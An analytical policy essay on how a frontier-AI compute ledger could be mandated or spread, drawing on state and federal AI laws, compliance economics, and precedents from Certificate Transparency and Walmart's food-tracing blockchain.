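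*New York Could Share Frontier AI Safety Reports Nationwide Without New Legislation* (Narayan, 2026) proposes that state regulators exchange the confidential safety reports they receive through a platform that financial regulators already use. Only officials would see the reports, but states could use the same platform to share compute figures if any state collected them.

Congress may change these rules. The FRONTIER Act, a House bill from July 2026, also applies above 10²⁶ operations. As first drafted, it would have barred states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers in areas such as transparency and audits, which could have blocked a state ledger. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) reports that a revised version, outlined on 19 November, would not override stricter state laws.

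*November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) adds that the revision would require disclosures and audits when AI systems help build new models with little human involvement. An auditor would probably want records of how the company used its compute. Democrats won both houses of Congress in November and appear eager to act on AI. But none of the three speakers at a panel described in *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026) was confident that a comprehensive law would pass within a year.

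### Whether developers comply

The best evidence on compliance comes from the training-data summaries that the AI Act has required since August 2025. In March 2026, Blankvoort and colleagues found no summaries from the leading developers, though some had published a paragraph or two about training data with their other documents. Models on sale before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply, but OpenAI, Google and xAI had all released new models since then. The summary for Microsoft's Phi model fell below the required standard, while the one for Apertus, a Swiss open model, received top marks.

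The Commission could not fine anyone at the time, so this result mainly shows how little a legal duty achieves without a penalty. Companies may have behaved differently since its powers took effect in August. A developer deciding purely on cost would comply if:

> chance of a penalty × size of the penalty > cost of complying

Suppose keeping compute records costs a developer $8 million a year, as in the earlier levy example, and a developer that keeps none has a 50% chance of paying a penalty. The penalty would have to exceed $16 million to make keeping records the less expensive choice. The EU's maximum of 3% of annual revenue would be nearly $1.4 billion for a company with Anthropic's revenue, which was about $46 billion at an annual rate in the second quarter of 2026. California's maximum of $1 million is far too low unless the state treats each missing record as a separate violation.

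Companies also obey laws to protect their reputations and avoid disputes with regulators, so the low fines may work better than this calculation suggests. New York can also charge $1,000 a day for a missing registration statement. The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* reports that a state spokesperson declined to explain how the state would enforce the law against unregistered companies.

### How browsers made certificate logs universal

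Certificate Transparency, the system of public logs whose proofs a compute ledger could use, spread mainly because of pressure from browser makers. Websites prove their identity with certificates issued by companies called certificate authorities. In 2011, intruders broke into DigiNotar, a Dutch authority, and issued themselves hundreds of false certificates. Someone used one to impersonate Google and spy on about 300,000 people, mostly in Iran. Almost any authority could issue a certificate for any website, and the website's owner had no reliable way of finding out.

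Google engineers designed the logs to expose such certificates, and the first log opened in 2013. Authorities had little reason to use it. They would have to change their systems, while the benefit would go to websites and their visitors. They could not easily raise prices either, especially after Let's Encrypt, a non-profit authority, began giving certificates away in 2015. These conditions are close to those in which the supply-chain model predicts that adoption will fail. But Google also made Chrome, the most popular browser, and could decide which certificates Chrome accepted.

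| Date | New requirement |
|---|---|
| January 2015 | Chrome shows a company's name beside the web address only if its certificate is in the logs |
| June 2016 | Chrome requires Symantec, a large authority, to log all its new certificates |
| April 2018 | Chrome requires every authority to log new public certificates |
| October 2018 | Apple introduces a similar requirement |
| February 2025 | Firefox follows on desktop computers |

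In September 2015, Google used the logs to find a certificate for google.com that it had never requested, issued by a Symantec subsidiary. Symantec said this was a test, and at first identified 23 such certificates. Further checks found 164 more, covering 76 web domains, and another 2,458 for domains that nobody had registered. Google singled out Symantec in 2016 because of these certificates.

In January 2017, researcher Andrew Ayer found more than 100 further suspicious certificates in the logs. Browser makers then gradually stopped trusting Symantec's certificates, and the company sold its certificate business to a competitor.

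Certificate authorities paid to change their own systems, without subsidy. Google, Cloudflare and several authorities ran the logs at their own expense. Most website owners didn't have to do anything, because the authority or its software handled the logging. Some organisations objected that the logs would reveal the names of internal servers or unannounced products. Chrome lets them switch off the requirement for chosen sites on computers they manage, but the requirement still applies to outside visitors.

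Google could enforce the rule easily because a browser can check a log's signed receipt almost instantly. Google also introduced the rule in stages and applied it only to new certificates, so existing websites kept working. A gatekeeper for a compute ledger could likewise begin with the largest new models and check automatically that each had an entry, although checking whether the entry was true would be harder.

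### Walmart's lettuce suppliers

A large customer can require its suppliers to use a shared ledger, as Walmart did in 2018. That spring, contaminated romaine lettuce made 210 people in the United States ill, and five died. Investigators struggled to trace the lettuce to particular farms. In September, Walmart told its suppliers of fresh leafy greens to use IBM Food Trust, a permissioned blockchain for recording the movement of food. Direct suppliers had to join by the end of January 2019 and make their products traceable to the farm by the end of September 2019.

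Walmart had already tried the system on sliced mangoes. By its account, tracing one packet took nearly seven days with existing records and 2.2 seconds with the blockchain. The comparison favors the blockchain because the 2.2 seconds excludes the time suppliers had spent entering the data. There is little public evidence about how many suppliers met the 2019 deadlines or how accurate their entries were.

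Suppliers had to pay for labelling and data entry, and IBM's fees for small companies started at about $100 a month. Walmart gained faster recalls and could avoid throwing away safe food. It was the farms' customer, so a supplier that refused to join risked losing a very large buyer. IBM also built TradeLens with similar technology, but shipping lines had to join a platform that a direct competitor partly controlled.

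The US government moved more slowly than Walmart. In 2022, the Food and Drug Administration published a rule requiring detailed tracing records for leafy greens by January 2026. The deadline was later postponed to July 2028, almost nine years after Walmart's deadline.

### Who could do the same in AI

The closest equivalents to a browser are the cloud marketplaces run by Amazon, Google and Microsoft, where businesses choose among models from several developers. Each marketplace could refuse to list any large new model that lacks a receipt from the ledger. More than 40% of Anthropic's revenue comes through these three companies, or over $18 billion a year at its second-quarter rate. Some customers would buy directly instead, but the potential loss would still be much larger than a $1 million fine.

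If Amazon, Google or Microsoft refused to offer a popular model on its marketplace, it would lose sales to competitors, so the three would probably have to act together. An agreement to exclude a developer could raise competition concerns. Amazon and Google have also invested in Anthropic, and Microsoft in OpenAI, so they have another reason to avoid confronting those developers.

Cloud companies could check earlier, when a developer rents the chips. A provider could ask for a ledger number before renting out enough chips for a large run, then confirm the chip-hours afterwards. According to the JRC study, compute providers may be able to verify usage without seeing proprietary information. Checks by cloud companies wouldn't work for a developer that owns its data centres, as Google does. A developer could also leave a strict provider for a lenient one, so a law requiring all large providers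 to check would be more reliable than a voluntary scheme.

There are fewer chip makers, and Nvidia has recently shown that it can impose conditions. Lau and colleagues report that Nvidia will require some overseas cloud providers to verify the location of its chips. The company announced this while its chief executive was preparing to testify to Congress about sales to China and lawmakers were considering tighter export controls. Suppliers may be more willing to police their customers when the suppliers themselves face punishment. But Nvidia has less power over chips it has already delivered, and none over those that Google and Amazon design.

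Government approval has also become an informal barrier. An executive order in June 2026 called for developers to give the US government access to new models for up to 30 days before release. In *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*, De Mooy (2026) notes that participation is voluntary, but thinks companies probably expect resisting to hurt them more than complying. In the following weeks, the government used an export control order to shut down Anthropic's frontier models for 19 days, and OpenAI released GPT-5.6 under restrictions that lasted two weeks.

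A government with that much influence could easily ask for a compute record with the model. But the White House plans to keep its review framework secret, so the public and other developers would gain little from that record. De Mooy wants the White House to publish its criteria for choosing models, set a maximum review period and give written reasons for its decisions. A ledger requirement would need similar limits, or officials could use a disputed entry as an excuse to hold back a model for political reasons.

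Government agencies could also do as Walmart did and put a ledger clause in their purchasing contracts. An agency's influence depends on how much the developer needs its business, and a developer with more customers than it can serve might decline the contract. Private customers have less reason to require a ledger, since they can learn little about the product from compute figures. They would benefit more from requiring checkpoint fingerprints.

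Insurers can set conditions for cover, but a developer that dislikes the conditions can go uninsured. Insurers would become gatekeepers only if the law or major customers required developers to be insured.

### Objections to a mandate

Compulsory records might burden small companies. Matt Schruers, who heads a technology trade group, told the panel Keith reported on that inconsistent state rules burden smaller businesses most and could drive some services out of a state. A high compute threshold would address much of this concern, because few small companies could afford to train a model that reaches it. At the speed assumed for Developer A, 10²⁶ operations take about 69 million H100-hours, which would cost nearly $140 million at a rental price of $2 per chip-hour.

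A small company that fine-tunes another developer's frontier model should also be exempt, because SB 53 covers only developers that have used, or plan to use, that much compute themselves. The threshold will protect small companies less as chips become cheaper. If the cost of an operation fell by 30% a year, the same run would cost about $23 million after five years. Governments would then have to raise the threshold or reduce the duties of companies with little revenue, as the state laws already do.

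Moving abroad would not by itself exempt a developer from New York's law, which covers any frontier model developed, deployed or operating even partly in the state. Withdrawing from New York, California, Illinois and the EU would mean giving up an enormous market. Mandates are much weaker against a company that trains a model abroad and uses it only there, or a foreign developer that gives its weights away and has no sales to lose. Export controls cover some of these cases. In November 2026, for example, the Commerce Department issued an interim rule on Chinese developers that rent restricted chips through overseas data centres.

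Early rules may also become outdated. The threshold of 10²⁶ operations in the 2023 order reappears in all three state laws and the FRONTIER Act. If frontier training compute doubles every six months, as the UN Scientific Advisory Board estimates, it grows 64-fold in three years. A threshold that no known model had reached in 2023 would then cover many models well behind the frontier. De Mooy adds that developers can arrange their training to stay below a threshold.

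*Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment report on SB 53 (Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), says that acting early may entrench ineffective policies, while waiting may leave society exposed to serious risks. It recommends starting with rules that produce evidence, which favours a duty to keep records over a limit on training. California will review its definitions every year, partly to see whether outsiders can verify which models they cover. But the reviewers can only recommend changes, which take effect only if the legislature adopts them. A better law would require the record and leave the threshold, format and counting method to regulations.

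A related problem with audits, according to Schruers, is that lawmakers first have to define what an auditor should measure. Compute is easier to define than safety, but regulators would still have to choose a counting rule, and that choice could triple Developer B's total.

The hardest objection to dismiss is that the largest developers will shape the rules to suit themselves. They know the most about frontier training, and regulators depend on a small group of specialists who move between government, research and industry. Since working on the Carnegie report, one contributor has joined Anthropic, another has joined the California office that receives developers' reports, and an adviser has joined OpenAI.

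Developers could press for a counting rule that favours their own training methods, or for audits too expensive for newcomers. Doug Fiefia, a Utah legislator on the same panel, said his colleagues were considering how to prevent conflicts of interest when companies choose and pay their auditors. Assigning auditors at random and paying them from a common fund would help, as would publishing the counting rules and inviting smaller developers to challenge them. Without a mandate, though, the largest developers would have even more control, because they could decide what to disclose.

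### Who pays under a mandate

The two-firm illustration shows how a mandate differs from a transfer. The ledger is worth 10 to each consumer, and joining costs each firm 3 per consumer. The table compares the results with those without a ledger.

| | Each consumer | Each firm | Everyone together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mandate, prices unchanged | +10 | −3 | +4 |
| Mandate, prices rise by 6 | +4 | 0 | +4 |
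| Transfer of 4 to each firm | +2 | +1 | +4 |

Both methods bring the ledger into use and create the same total surplus. Under a mandate, the firms pay unless they can raise prices. If competition forces them to absorb the loss, a firm may eventually leave the market, which would seriously harm an industry with so few companies. If prices rise enough to cover the cost, consumers pay as much as they would under a transfer of 3 to each firm. AI developers with high margins could absorb the cost of record-keeping much more easily than the firms in the model.

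A voluntary transfer also tests whether the ledger is worth its cost. If joining cost each of the two firms 6, the ledger would cost 12 and provide a benefit of 10, so consumers would refuse to fund it. A mandate or a compulsory levy could impose the ledger anyway, for a combined loss of 2. Most of the benefit of a compute ledger is a reduced risk of serious harm, which nobody buys directly, so a government would have to estimate its value in either case.

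Developers may not oppose a mandate. In the earlier game, a developer gained 5 from seeing its rival's record and lost 3 by keeping its own. With an open ledger, each preferred to stay out, so both ended up with nothing. A law that made both keep records would give each a gain of 2, minus any harm from exposing its plans to the other. If that harm is less than 2, each could have good reason to ask for a law that binds both, even if it would refuse to join alone.
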